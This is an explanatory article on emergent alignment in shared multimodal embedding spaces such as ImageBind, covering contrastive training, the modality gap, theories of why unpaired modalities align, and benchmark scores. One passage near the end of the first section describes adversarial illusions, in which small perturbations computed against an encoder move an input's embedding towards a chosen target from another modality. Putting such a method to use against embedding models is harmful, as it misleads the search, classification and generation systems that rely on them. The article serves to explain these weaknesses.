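# Emergent alignment between modalities never paired in training, and the security of shared embedding spaces

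## What is a shared embedding space, and what is emergent alignment?

A shared embedding space is a space of vectors into which a machine-learning system maps different kinds of input, such as pictures, sounds and sentences, so that software can compare any two of them directly. Emergent alignment occurs in some of these spaces when two inputs of different kinds but the same meaning land close together, even though the training data never paired those kinds.

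Suppose engineers train a model on two collections of data, one of photographs with captions and one of video frames with the sound from the same moment. Neither collection pairs recordings with words. The engineers then give the trained model a recording of a dog's bark and a list of words, and the vector for "dog" is closer to the vector for the bark than the vectors for "rain" or "violin" are. Images provide the link, because dogs appear both in photographs captioned "dog" and in videos with barking on the soundtrack. The best-known model that works this way is ImageBind, which Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) at Meta presented in *IMAGEBIND*.

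In this literature, "alignment" means closeness of vectors, not the better-known sense of an AI system's goals agreeing with human ones. Many researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear only once a model is large enough, and Meta's announcement of *ImageBind* (2023) uses it that way in places. In "emergent alignment", it means only that the model was not trained on data pairing the two modalities.

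### Encoders, embeddings and closeness

A modality is a kind of input, such as text, images, audio, depth maps (images that record distance instead of colour), thermal images or motion-sensor readings. An encoder is a neural network that turns an input of one modality into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the input's embedding. Google's current embedding model produces 3,072 numbers per input by default (Choi and Duerig, 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*). The useful information is in where embeddings lie relative to one another, since a person can learn very little from any single number.

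The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The denominator divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

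Real embeddings are not spread out evenly enough for a raw similarity score to mean much on its own. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took 5,000 embeddings from each of three trained encoders and compared every pair from the same encoder. The average similarities were 0.56, 0.47 and 0.51, even though most of the inputs were unrelated. A score of 0.5 may therefore not be evidence that two inputs are related. Software normally uses the ranking instead, choosing the candidate that scores highest.

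Encoders start with random weights, so their embeddings of matching inputs are unrelated at first. Contrastive training aligns them using batches of matching pairs, such as 1,000 photographs with their captions. It adjusts the encoders so that each photograph's embedding moves towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other 999. A batch of N pairs contains N correct combinations and N² − N incorrect ones, so 1,000 pairs give 999,000 incorrect combinations. Aytar, Vondrick and Torralba (2017) explain in *See, Hear, and Read* why the incorrect combinations are needed: if training rewarded similarity alone, the encoders could ignore their inputs and produce the same constant vector every time. The usual loss function for contrastive training is InfoNCE.

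Even after training, the modalities do not mix fully. Liang and colleagues found that the image embeddings of CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, occupy one region of the space and its text embeddings another. With the embeddings on a sphere of radius 1, the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart. They called this the modality gap, and also found it in models of video, medical images and amino-acid sequences. Its cause is disputed. Liang and colleagues argue that two encoders with random weights already map their inputs into separate narrow cones before training, and that contrastive training then keeps the cones apart. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) removed that starting difference by giving two encoders identical weights and feeding them differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits.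 The embeddings overlapped at first but separated as soon as training began, at least with the loss at its sharpest settings. A gap can therefore arise without any difference in modality or starting weights, though random starting weights may also contribute to it in models like CLIP.

Because of the gap, the bark's nearest neighbours in the whole space are probably other sounds. "Dog" is nearest only among words, and emergent alignment is closeness in this relative sense.

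### Counting the pairs

Two modalities are a trained pair if the training data includes matching examples of them, and unpaired if it doesn't. In the simplest design, every trained pair includes the same modality, called the anchor. ImageBind uses images as the anchor and has encoders for six modalities: images, text, audio, depth, thermal images and motion-sensor readings.

With n modalities there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. If training pairs each modality only with the anchor, it covers n − 1 of these pairs and leaves out the other (n − 1)(n − 2)/2.

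| Modalities | Possible pairs | Trained pairs | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 (ImageBind) | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 36 |

So ImageBind has twice as many unpaired combinations as trained ones, and the ratio grows with every modality added. The ten unpaired combinations include text with audio, and less obvious ones such as thermal images with motion readings. The method is attractive because it doesn't require paired data for every combination. Meta's announcement gives examples of pairs that would be infeasible to collect, such as sound and thermal readings from a busy street, or a depth map and a written description of a seaside cliff.

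Other modalities can serve as the anchor. LanguageBind, another model of this family, uses text. So does *Omni-Embed-Mini* (Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues, 2026), which leaves an existing text encoder unchanged and fits speech, other audio, images, video and page scans to it. In materials science, *MatBind* (Yang, Chandran and colleagues, 2026) uses a material's crystal structure as the anchor and links three things to it: X-ray diffraction patterns, the density of states (how many states are open to electrons at each energy) and text descriptions. That makes three trained pairs and three untrained ones. Two of the untrained pairs work about as well as trained pairs. One of them, density of states with text, even beats the trained pair of structure and diffraction, because different crystals can produce nearly identical diffraction patterns. The third, density of states with diffraction,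 is weak, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the two have little information in common. Measured diffraction patterns and text from the literature would be a harder test, since Yang and colleagues simulated the patterns and generated the descriptions automatically from the structures.

### From translation to ImageBind

The effect first drew wide attention in machine translation. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) trained a single network on several languages, with a marker at the start of each sentence to name the target language. One model learned from English-Portuguese and English-Spanish sentence pairs, in both directions, but no Portuguese-Spanish pairs. It could still translate Portuguese into Spanish, scoring 24.75 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. A network trained directly on Portuguese-Spanish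 pairs scored 31.50, and translating first into English and then into Spanish scored 30.91.

The result had limits. A larger model scored only 9.14 translating directly from Spanish into Japanese, an unrelated language, compared with 18.00 through English. A little extra training on real Portuguese-Spanish sentences raised the Portuguese-Spanish score from 24.75 to 31.77. Johnson and colleagues also examined the internal vectors of a model trained on only two translation directions. Many of its Portuguese-Spanish translations were in a separate region from the trained directions, and translations further from their trained counterparts tended to be worse (a correlation of −0.42).

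Aytar and colleagues extended the idea to sound, images and text. They trained a network on more than 750,000 Flickr videos, with over a year of sound in total, and millions of sentences describing images. Each training image was paired with either a sound or a sentence, never both. To test the network, they paid workers to describe 1,000 videos, then had it search the 1,000 descriptions for the one that matched each sound. Random guessing would give the correct description a median rank of 500. The network's median rank was about 140, and 135 when it searched for the sound that matched each description.

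They describe this as only slightly worse than the network's matching of sounds with images, which it had trained on. That seems generous, since the same network's median rank between sounds and images was about 48, though on a different test set. The network learned in two ways. A ranking loss pulled matching pairs together, much as contrastive training does now, and every branch also learned to imitate the output of one image classifier. Imitation alone gave a sound-text rank of about 141, and the ranking loss alone gave about 190. Much of the link between sound and text therefore came from imitating the shared classifier, and somewhat less came from pulling pairs together, the method later models rely on. Even so, the ranking loss alone did much better than the rank of 500 expected by chance.

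CLIP, in 2021, made contrastive training the standard method. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, a figure that *BrewCLIP* (2024) cites. It can sort images into categories without any examples of them: software embeds the name of each category, usually inside a short phrase, and picks the one closest to the image. Several groups then added sound, in ways that are easy to confuse:

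- AudioCLIP added an audio encoder and trained it against text as well as images. As *BLAT* (2023) explains, the texts were the event labels of AudioSet, a large collection of video soundtracks. Audio and text are a trained pair in AudioCLIP, so its skill at matching them is not emergent.
- *Wav2CLIP* (2021) left CLIP unchanged and trained an audio encoder to match CLIP's embeddings of video frames. Text played no part in that stage.
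- Zhao, Hessel and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting the Dots between Audio and Text without Parallel Data*, also used images as the pivot between sound and text. With sounds as queries, their model beat the best supervised system at finding captions in the Clotho collection by 2.2 percentage points. According to *BLAT*, they also used CLIP to pick captions for sound clips automatically, which produces audio-text pairs of a kind, though no person ever matched them.

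Zhao and colleagues found that adding a few hundred real pairs raised accuracy on one set of city sounds by 8%, but they estimated that human-level performance on some tasks would take about two million pairs.

ImageBind extended the approach to six modalities and named the effect. Girdhar and colleagues note the parallel with translation. On a test with fifty classes of environmental sound, ImageBind chose the right class name 66.9% of the time with no audio-text pairs in training. AudioCLIP, which was trained with labels, reached 68.6%, so the missing pairs lowered accuracy only slightly. Both models were far below the best specialised system of the time, which reached 97.0%.

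### What takes the embeddings as input

People rarely look at embeddings, which instead go to a downstream system, meaning any classifier, search engine, captioner or generator that takes embeddings as input. Mistral, which released an open-weight model for images, video and text on November 30, 2026, notes that search, classification and removing duplicates all consist of finding a vector's nearest neighbours.

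Google lists similar uses for Gemini Embedding 2, which puts text, images, video, audio and documents in one space. It also lists retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using material found by a search. The model's technical report, *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026), also mentions video recommendation and search by sound. AI agents are a growing group of users. Alibaba's *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) gives the example of a maintenance agent that investigates a strange noise from a machine. The agent searches with the recording and a short description, and may get back a repair video, a diagram from a manual or an old service record.

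Image generators can also use the shared space. Girdhar and colleagues fed ImageBind's sound embeddings into a version of the image generator DALL-E 2 built to accept CLIP's text embeddings, and it produced pictures that fit the sounds. The generator needed no training on sound because the embedding of a recording could replace the embedding of a sentence.

That convenience also creates the security problem. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that alters a model's output but that a person barely notices, if at all. An attacker with a copy of an image encoder can calculate how to adjust each pixel to move the image's embedding towards a chosen target, and can repeat this many times. A perturbation budget caps the total change. A budget of 16/255, for instance, lets each colour value move by at most 16 steps on its scale of 0 to 255. In a shared space, the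 target may belong to another modality, and the result is then called an adversarial illusion. An example is a photograph of a dog whose embedding lies next to that of an unrelated sentence.

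## How does training on some pairs align the others?

ImageBind is the clearest case to study because its two most important encoders already existed. Girdhar and colleagues took an image encoder with 630 million parameters and a text encoder with 302 million from OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP trained on billions of captioned images. They froze both, so every image and sentence kept a fixed position in the embedding space. They then trained new encoders for audio, depth, thermal images and motion readings to align with those positions.

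### Fitting new encoders to fixed images

The four new encoders are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The audio encoder takes two seconds of sound as a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is at each moment. The depth and thermal encoders take single-channel images. The motion encoder takes five seconds of readings from an accelerometer and a gyroscope. A final layer gives every embedding the same number of entries, and the software then scales each embedding to length 1.

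Each new modality has its own collection of pairs with images or video frames:

| New modality | Source of the pairs | Training pairs | Batch size | Temperature τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | AudioSet (YouTube videos) | about 2 million videos | 2,048 | 0.05 |
| Depth | SUN RGB-D | about 5,000 | 512 | 0.2 |
| Thermal | LLVIP (street scenes in low light) | 12,025 | 512 | 0.1 |
| Motion | Ego4D (first-person video) | 510,142 clips | 512 | 0.2 |

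None of this training used text or labels. For example, AudioSet comes with 527 category names for its sounds, but Girdhar and colleagues left them out. The largest collection is about 400 times the size of the smallest, so they repeated the depth pairs 50 times.

Each batch contains only one kind of pair. For audio, it holds 2,048 video clips. The frozen image encoder turns two frames from each clip into an embedding, and the audio encoder does the same with the sound from the same moment. The software compares every image with every sound, then adjusts the audio encoder to reduce the InfoNCE loss. For image number i in the batch, the loss is

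L = −log [ exp(q_i · k_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j / τ) ]

- q_i is the embedding of image i.
- k_i is the embedding of the sound that belongs to it, and k_j is the embedding of sound number j. The sum Σ_j runs over all the sounds in the batch, including the right one.
- q_i · k_j is the dot product of the two embeddings, which equals their cosine similarity because both have length 1.
- exp(x) is e to the power x, which makes every score positive and enlarges the differences between them.
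- τ, the temperature, sets how much it enlarges them. At 0.05, a sound whose cosine is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight. At 0.2 it gets only 1.6 times the weight.

The fraction is the right sound's share of the total weight. A share of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows as the share shrinks. Training also applies the formula in the other direction, matching each sound to its image, and adds the two losses.

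This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every cosine multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which leaves the loss unchanged. If the right sound scores 0.5 higher than each of the other 2,047 at a temperature of 0.05, it gets 91% of the weight and the loss is 0.09, whether the scores are 0.9 against 0.4 or 0.3 against −0.2. A matching pair must score well above the alternatives, but its own score doesn't have to be high.

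*The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) attributes the modality gap in CLIP to this loss itself, and not to random starting weights.

None of these batches contains text. However, a frame showing a dog already has a fixed embedding, which OpenCLIP uses to rank captions about dogs above other captions. Training moves the embedding of the bark towards the embeddings of such frames. Whether this also brings the bark near the word "dog" depends on the definition of "near".

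### Closeness does not carry over

The usual explanation is transitive: the sound is close to the image and the image is close to the text, so the sound must be close to the text. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, worked out how far such reasoning goes. Angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality, so the angle from sound to text is at most the angle from sound to image plus the angle from image to text. Write a for the cosine between sound and image, and b for the cosine between image and text. Then

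ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ cos(sound, text) ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Neither limit can be improved, because both occur. When the three vectors lie in one plane with the sound and the text on opposite sides of the image, the cosine equals the lower limit. If a and b are equal, the lower limit simplifies to 2a² − 1:

| Cosine on each trained link | Angle | Guaranteed cosine between sound and text |
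|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.62 |
| 0.71 | 45° | 0 |
| 0.50 | 60° | −0.50 |
| 0.29 | 73° | −0.83 |

The last row is the realistic one because matching images and texts in ImageBind have a cosine of about 0.29. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) also describes the closeness of genuine matches in such models as relatively weak. At these values, the sound and the text could point in almost opposite directions while each kept its trained similarity to the image.

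Even high cosines may not be enough to rank candidates correctly. Suppose the image scores 0.9 with both the sound and the right caption, and 0.3 with a wrong caption. The right caption might then score only 0.62 with the sound, and the wrong one as much as 0.69.

So transitivity of closeness can't be why ImageBind works, but the inequality suggests another explanation. The middle of the permitted range is ab, and the cosine between the sound and the text lands near ab if what the sound shares with the image only by accident is unrelated to what the text shares with it by accident. With 0.29 on both links, ab is about 0.08, which is very small but enough to pick out the right caption if the wrong ones score lower.

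### The shared meaning carries over

Several studies of CLIP suggest a better explanation, based on splitting each embedding into parts. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) computes the average embedding of each modality, its centre, and subtracts it from every embedding of that modality. *Hide and Seek* (2026) models what is left. In its model, the embeddings of a dog photograph and the phrase "an image of a dog" contain the same dog vector, added to different modality centres. Real embeddings also contain a remainder, which reflects details such as a photograph's camera angle or a caption's wording.

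A small artificial example shows why this helps. Give each concept k its own direction e_k, at right angles to the direction of every other concept. Give text and audio their own offset directions, o_T and o_A, at right angles to each other and to all the concepts. Then let

text about k = 0.3 e_k + 0.954 o_T

sound of k = 0.3 e_k + 0.954 o_A

Both vectors have length 1. The word "dog" and the sound of a dog share only the direction e_dog, so their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The sound of a dog and the word "rain" share no direction, so their cosine is 0. The sound is therefore closer to "dog" than to any of the wrong words, however many there are, even though the angle between it and "dog" is about 85 degrees.

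The transitive argument holds only for the concept part of the embeddings. If images follow the same pattern with their own offset, then the picture, the word and the sound of a dog all contain exactly 0.3 e_dog. The concept parts of both trained pairs therefore have a cosine of 1, and by the inequality the untrained pair must too. The offsets make the overall cosine small but don't change the order of the candidates.

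o_T and o_A need not be at right angles for this to work. If they overlap, every word's score with every sound rises by the same amount. *Hide and Seek* similarly points out that in image search, the product of the dog vector with the centre of the images is the same for every image, so it cannot affect their order.

One situation where offsets cause trouble is a search through a collection that mixes modalities. In the example, the bark has a cosine of 0.91 with a recording of rain because both contain the audio offset, so unrelated sounds rank above the word "dog". *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) splits a similarity score into two parts, the component along the main direction between images and text and the remainder, and argues that the importance of each part depends on what a task holds fixed. Choosing among words for one sound keeps both modalities fixed, whereas in a mixed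 search the modality of the results varies.

The other situation arises when a candidate's embedding has a component along the query's offset. Suppose the embedding of "rain" also contains 0.1 o_A. Its cosine with every sound that isn't rain is then 0.095, slightly higher than the correct word's 0.09, so "rain" would be the top result for almost every recording. Ranking with small margins works only if such components are even smaller than the margins.

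This account is plausible but has not been proven for ImageBind. The studies behind it concern images and text, and the directions that represent real concepts are not all at right angles. Extending the account to sound depends on how the audio encoder learned. The encoder had to distinguish between frozen image embeddings, and the most useful information for doing so is whatever sounds and images have in common. The loss does not require this shared information to match what captions contain.

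### When direct comparison gives the right order

Che and Eysenbach have a proof for a more idealised case. Che and Eysenbach (2025), in *The "Law" of the Unconscious Contrastive Learner*, treat embeddings as a record of probabilities. A sound does not belong to just one image, and neither does a caption. To find out how well a caption fits a sound, one can go through every image, multiply how well it fits the sound by how well it fits the caption, and average the results. With embeddings A for the sound, B for an image and C for the caption, this gives

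p(caption | sound) / p(caption) = K × average over images of exp(A · B + B · C)

The left side is how much more probable the caption becomes once the sound is known, and K is a constant. The exponent equals B · (A + C). If the image embeddings are spread evenly over a sphere, the average depends only on the length of A + C. That length is √(2 + 2 cos(A, C)), so the average rises with the cosine between the sound and the caption. Ranking captions by their cosine with the sound then gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood, although training never compared sounds with captions.

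The proof needs three assumptions:

- Once the image is known, the sound gives no further information about the caption.
- Training has made the similarity scores match the true probability ratios, up to a constant.
- The embeddings of each modality are spread evenly over the sphere.

The last assumption conflicts with the modality gap. If the embeddings of two modalities were each spread evenly over the sphere, both sets would be centred at its middle, with no gap between them. Che and Eysenbach tested whether CLIP's embeddings of the AudioSet category names were evenly spread and found no significant departure from evenness (p = 0.09). But the test used only 600 to 700 names, and a non-significant result is weak evidence that the embeddings are evenly spread.

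The second assumption is also doubtful for plain cosines. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, it can only represent ratios between 1/e and e, or about 0.37 to 2.7. Dividing by a temperature widens the range but leaves it finite.

These assumptions are sufficient for direct comparison to rank correctly, but evidently not all of them are necessary. In an experiment with artificial data, Che and Eysenbach generated B at random and made A and C from it by linear maps with added noise. They trained a model on 5,000 A–B pairs and 5,000 B–C pairs, then tested whether it could pick the right C for each A from 32 candidates. With cosine similarity as the score, direct comparison did very well, while averaging over B did badly.

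The two methods were about equally accurate on real recordings. By direct comparison, ImageBind picked the right text for a sound out of 25 candidates 29.1% of the time. Averaging over images, with ImageBind linking sounds to images and CLIP linking images to text, gave 29.4%. Random guessing would give 4%. The similar results fit the theory, although they don't show that the two methods rank the captions in the same order.

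A further experiment shows that the trained pairs must share embeddings of their common modality, such as text, for direct comparison to work well. CLIP links images with text, and CLAP links audio with text. Each has its own text encoder, and nothing connects the two embedding spaces. When Che and Eysenbach compared CLIP's images directly with CLAP's sounds, the right match was among the first ten results only 14% of the time. Averaging over text labels, each embedded by both models, raised this to 62%. LanguageBind, which trains its other encoders against one text encoder, reached 70% by direct comparison.

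Direct comparison handles ambiguity poorly because a single vector has to represent every possible meaning. Che and Eysenbach built a maze in which an agent had to reach "the first column", a description that fits many squares. Direct comparison tended to steer the agent towards the average position of those squares. In one case the shortest route led straight left, but the agent first went right. Averaging over possible future positions gave the correct direction, and it raised success rates across the mazes by 20 to 30%.

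### When the anchor misses what the others share

The assumption that a sound adds no information about the caption once the image is known can fail in a way that no amount of sound-image and image-caption data would fix. Che and Eysenbach prove this with three yes-or-no variables, which could represent a dog's sound (excited or calm), its coat colour in a photograph (brown or black) and its mood according to a caption (excited or calm). Coat colour is unrelated to mood. In one world the captions always describe the mood correctly, and in another they give it at random. The sound-image pairs are the same in both worlds, and so are the image-caption pairs. Only the sound-caption pairs differ, and training never includes them.

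No method can distinguish these worlds using only the two sets of pairs. Emergent alignment therefore relies on something besides the pairs, usually the assumption that the anchor contains most of what the other two modalities share. When Che and Eysenbach added a hidden variable that affected A and C but not B, accuracy fell as the variable's effect grew stronger.

This helps explain why alignment through crystal structures worked so well in the materials model of Yang and colleagues. Their text descriptions came from the structure alone, so once the structure is known, the density of states adds no information about the description, and the assumption holds by construction. They take the successful alignment of density of states and text as a sign that the modalities meet "through physics rather than through explicit pairing".

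Jeong, Namgung and colleagues (2024), in *Anchors Aweigh! Sail for Optimal Unified Multi-Modal Representations*, describe the same weakness in terms of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They prove that if a frozen anchor embedding retains less than ε of information about its input, no other encoder can share ε or more with it. A poor image encoder therefore limits every modality aligned to it. A perfect one lets each modality share as much information with images as the data permit, but it doesn't guarantee how much the other modalities share with each other, because the training objective has no term for that.

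These results concern the information that embeddings contain about each other, and they imply little about the cosines between them. Jeong and colleagues themselves give an example in which cat and dog images are at (1, 0) and (0, 2), while the words "cat" and "dog" are at (0, 2) and (1, 0). The images and words contain full information about each other, since either can be worked out from the other, but every nearest neighbour is wrong.

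Not every kind of training on overlapping pairs connects the pair missing from training. Tran, Dicente Cid and colleagues (2023), in *Training Transitive and Commutative Multimodal Transformers with LoReTTa*, trained models to generate one modality from another, using digits as images, text and speech. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. A model trained on text-image and text-speech pairs had a perplexity of 104.27 on image-speech pairs, compared with 4.42 for a model trained directly on image-speech pairs. The gap was smaller, but still present, when images or speech were the shared modality instead of text.

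A likely reason is that a generative model can learn to continue from text to speech and from text to images without learning to continue from an image to speech. Contrastive training doesn't let the pairs be learned separately in this way, because every encoder has to produce vectors that the same dot product can compare. Tran and colleagues reduced the perplexity to 5.04 by having the model generate the missing modality during training and learn from its own output.

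### When the anchor contains what the others cannot predict

An anchor can also contain details that the other modality lacks, such as the colour of a dog's coat, which a photograph shows but a bark doesn't reveal. In their work on a method called Platonic Reasoning, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove that such details limit how well any encoder can align with the anchor. They use the theorem to build a system whose networks never train on paired data, but the limit applies regardless of how the encoder learns or how many pairs it sees.

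Let g be the frozen anchor, here an image encoder with d outputs, and let f be any encoder of another modality, here audio, with k outputs. The theorem assumes that both are centred and whitened, meaning that each output has mean 0 and variance 1 and the outputs of one encoder are uncorrelated. Centring removes the modality offsets. The theorem then allows a rotation Q of the anchor's space to fit the audio space as well as possible. The measure of alignment is the average dot product of f(sound) with Q g(image) over true pairs, which is at most k.

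The sound encoder has no access to the image. Over all the images that could accompany a given sound, its output stays the same, so only the average of their embeddings affects the score. Balestriero and LeCun call this average the predictable part of the anchor. Some directions of the anchor are easy to predict from sound and others impossible. For each direction of the predictable part there is a highest correlation that any function of the sound can reach with it. Let ρ be the mean of the k largest of these correlations, counting 0 for any that are missing. Then

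best possible alignment ≤ kρ

An encoder reaches the ceiling only if its outputs cover the most predictable directions. When k = d, the average squared distance between matching embeddings is at least 2k(1 − ρ).

For example, an anchor might have two outputs, one for the kind of animal and one for the colour of its coat. If sound predicts the animal perfectly and the colour not at all, the correlations are 1 and 0, so ρ is 0.5. An audio encoder with two outputs can then reach an alignment of at most 1 out of 2. The squared distance between its outputs and the anchor's averages at least 2, compared with 0 for perfect alignment and 4 for unrelated encoders. Extra pairs don't raise this limit on alignment, because the sound contains no information about coat colour.

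Balestriero and LeCun point out that this part of the theorem is classical and combines known results on correlation and rotation. They add a second part under the stronger assumption that both modalities record the same underlying state of the world, each with independent details of its own. The misalignment then splits exactly into three amounts: the independent detail in one encoder, the independent detail in the other, and the difference in what they encode about the shared state. It is zero only if both encode the same facts about the state and nothing else. A caption that describes only part of a photograph breaks the assumption, but the ceiling from the first part still applies.

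The theorem limits how well sound or text can align with images, but not how well they can align with each other. Suppose the audio and text encoders each have one output for the kind of animal and one for its mood, while the image encoder has outputs for animal and colour. Sound and text could then match on both outputs, although each matches images on only one. But training an encoder only against images wouldn't push it to represent mood at all, let alone in the same way as another encoder. Applying the theorem to ImageBind also requires care, since ImageBind compares embeddings by cosine similarity without whitening or rotating them.

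### Compatible with a third, but not with each other

Alignment can also fail to be transitive if compatibility between two modalities means that a simple function can convert the embeddings of one into those of the other. Sloboda (2026), in *Sheaf-Laplacian Obstruction and Projection Hardness*, studies separately trained encoders and defines the "projection hardness" of a pair as the complexity of the simplest function that converts one embedding into the other within a chosen error.

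His proof uses zigzag functions. Let modality a be a number between 0 and 1. A zigzag with 10 straight pieces turns a into modality c, and another zigzag with 10 pieces turns c into b. Each piece of the first zigzag runs through all 10 pieces of the second, so the function from a to b has 100 pieces. A neural network with one hidden layer needs a unit for every bend, so nine units are enough for each stage, but converting a directly to b takes 99. If "compatible" means "convertible with at most 20 units", then a is compatible with c, and c with b, but a is not compatible with b.

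This proves non-transitivity, but it isn't an argument against anchors, because the route through the middle modality is easy here and only the direct conversion is hard. Moreover, ImageBind's large encoders can do the complicated processing before they produce embeddings, which are then compared with a dot product instead of being converted by a small network.

Sloboda's other construction has more bearing on shared spaces. The data form two clusters, one where the embeddings of modality b equal those of a, and one where they equal those of a with the sign reversed. Each cluster has a perfect conversion, but no single multiplier works for both. Sloboda measures such conflicts with a mathematical structure called a sheaf. He attaches a local conversion to every point of a graph and adds up the squared differences between the conversions at neighbouring points. With conversions of +1 and −1,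 every edge between the clusters contributes 4. A total of zero on a connected graph would mean that one conversion works everywhere. A model could link two modalities correctly for animals and incorrectly for machines, and an average over all examples would hide the difference. Sloboda tested both constructions only on artificial data, so it is still an open question how often real modalities behave this way.

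## How is emergent alignment measured?

Researchers measure emergent alignment by giving a model a task that links two modalities never paired in its training, then comparing its score with chance. The standard tasks are classification and retrieval, and both depend only on how the model ranks a list of candidates. Some studies also report the average cosine similarity of matching pairs, a measure that is easy to misread.

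### Classification and retrieval

Zero-shot classification works for other modalities as it does for images in CLIP. The software picks the class whose name, placed in a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", has the text embedding closest to the recording's embedding. The score is the percentage of recordings classified correctly. Girdhar and colleagues call the test "emergent zero-shot" if the model never trained on text paired with that modality. The term "zero-shot" alone also covers models such as AudioCLIP, which did train on such pairs.

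Small choices in this procedure affect the score. Girdhar and colleagues kept CLIP's phrases unchanged, so they compared even sounds with descriptions of photographs. In *LanguageBind*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gained about 1% on depth maps by writing "depth photo" instead of "photo". One of the ten room types in the NYU depth test is "other". Girdhar and colleagues represented it by 18 names, including "basement" and "cafe", and counted the highest of the 18 similarities, which gave "other" 18 chances to be chosen.

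AudioSet needs a different score because one clip can contain several sounds. For each of its 527 classes, the software ranks all clips by their similarity to the class name. A class's average precision is high if the clips that contain the sound rank first. Averaging this score over all classes gives the mean average precision (mAP).

Retrieval tests use whole descriptions as queries. The Clotho test set has 1,045 recordings with five descriptions each. For each description, the model ranks all the recordings by their similarity to it. Recall@K is the percentage of queries for which the right recording is among the first K results. Only the recording the description was written for counts as right, even if another fits equally well.

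With N candidates, random ranking gives a Recall@K of K/N, so results from collections of different sizes aren't comparable. Che and Eysenbach's 29.1%, for example, came from choosing among only 25 texts. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting the fraction of candidates closer to the query than the true match, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for a random one.

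### ImageBind's scores

Girdhar and colleagues published the first broad set of scores for emergent alignment in 2023. Each test below links text with a modality that was never paired with text in ImageBind's training.

| Test | Modality | Candidates | ImageBind | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Audio | 50 classes | 66.9% | 2.75% |
| VGGSound | Audio | 309 classes | 27.8% | 0.3% |
| AudioSet | Audio | 527 classes | 17.6 mAP | 0.6 mAP |
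| NYU | Depth | 10 classes | 54.0% | 10% |
| SUN | Depth | 19 classes | 35.1% | 5.3% |
| LLVIP | Thermal | 2 classes | 63.4% | 50% |
| Ego4D | Motion | 108 classes | 25.0% | 0.9% |
| Clotho, Recall@1 | Audio | 1,045 recordings | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| AudioCaps, Recall@1 | Audio | 796 recordings | 9.3% | 0.1% |

The chance levels for the two retrieval tests follow from the number of recordings, and the others are published figures. The 2.75% for ESC-50 is odd, since 50 equally common classes would give 2%. It may come from an actual run of random guesses, because 2.75% is exactly 11 out of 400 and each round of the test uses 400 recordings. The 0.9% for Ego4D assumes that every activity is equally likely to be guessed. If some activities are much more common than others, always guessing the most common one would score higher.

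All nine results are above chance, though the LLVIP result is only modestly above it. It is harder to say how much the lack of paired training data lowers accuracy. ImageBind came within two points of AudioCLIP on ESC-50, but AudioCLIP was a weak baseline. *EmergentBridge* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLAP, which was trained on captioned recordings, reaches 92.6% on ESC-50 and 46.2% on VGGSound. ImageBind scores 26 points lower on ESC-50 and 18 points lower on VGGSound.

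The quality of the pairs also affects retrieval results. AVFIC, trained on automatically matched captions, had a Recall@1 of 3.0% on Clotho and 8.7% on AudioCaps, both lower than ImageBind's. AudioCLIP, whose audio-text pairs used class labels instead of sentences, scored 3.2% and 3.5%. A fully supervised system scored 12.6% and 24.3%. A model trained on poor audio-text pairs can therefore do worse than one trained on no audio-text pairs, though the models compared here also differ in size and data.

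Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026) compared models more evenly in *Fusion Embedding* by testing several on the same 696 VGGSound clips, each with a video frame and a caption. Their own model adds audio to an existing image-text model by training only on audio-text pairs. The combination it was never trained on is therefore audio with images, while for ImageBind it is audio with text. The table gives Recall@10 in both directions, and chance is 1.4%.

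| Model | Audio to image / image to audio | Audio to text / text to audio |
|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 71.8% / 72.0% (trained) | 40.4% / 34.8% (emergent) |
| Fusion Embedding, version 0.2 | 41.8% / 44.0% (emergent) | 58.8% / 63.1% (trained) |

Each model outscores the other on the pair it trained on. The emergent scores for audio are between 55% and 69% of the other model's trained scores, and roughly 25 to 31 times chance.

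The same test shows why scores for different pairs of modalities can't be compared. Both models inherit their link between images and text from large-scale training, yet ImageBind matched frames and captions correctly only 28.2% of the time in one search direction and 24.3% in the other, lower than its emergent scores for audio and text. This is probably because the captions fit the sounds better than they fit the single frames, which would make image-text retrieval harder on these clips.

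### What the cosine itself shows

The third measure is the mean cosine similarity of n matching pairs, where u_i is the embedding of one input and v_i the embedding of its match:

alignment = (1/n) Σ_i cos(u_i, v_i)

Zhang and colleagues computed it for ImageBind on samples of 100 pairs. Before perturbing anything, they also computed it for the same kinds of input paired with wrong targets.

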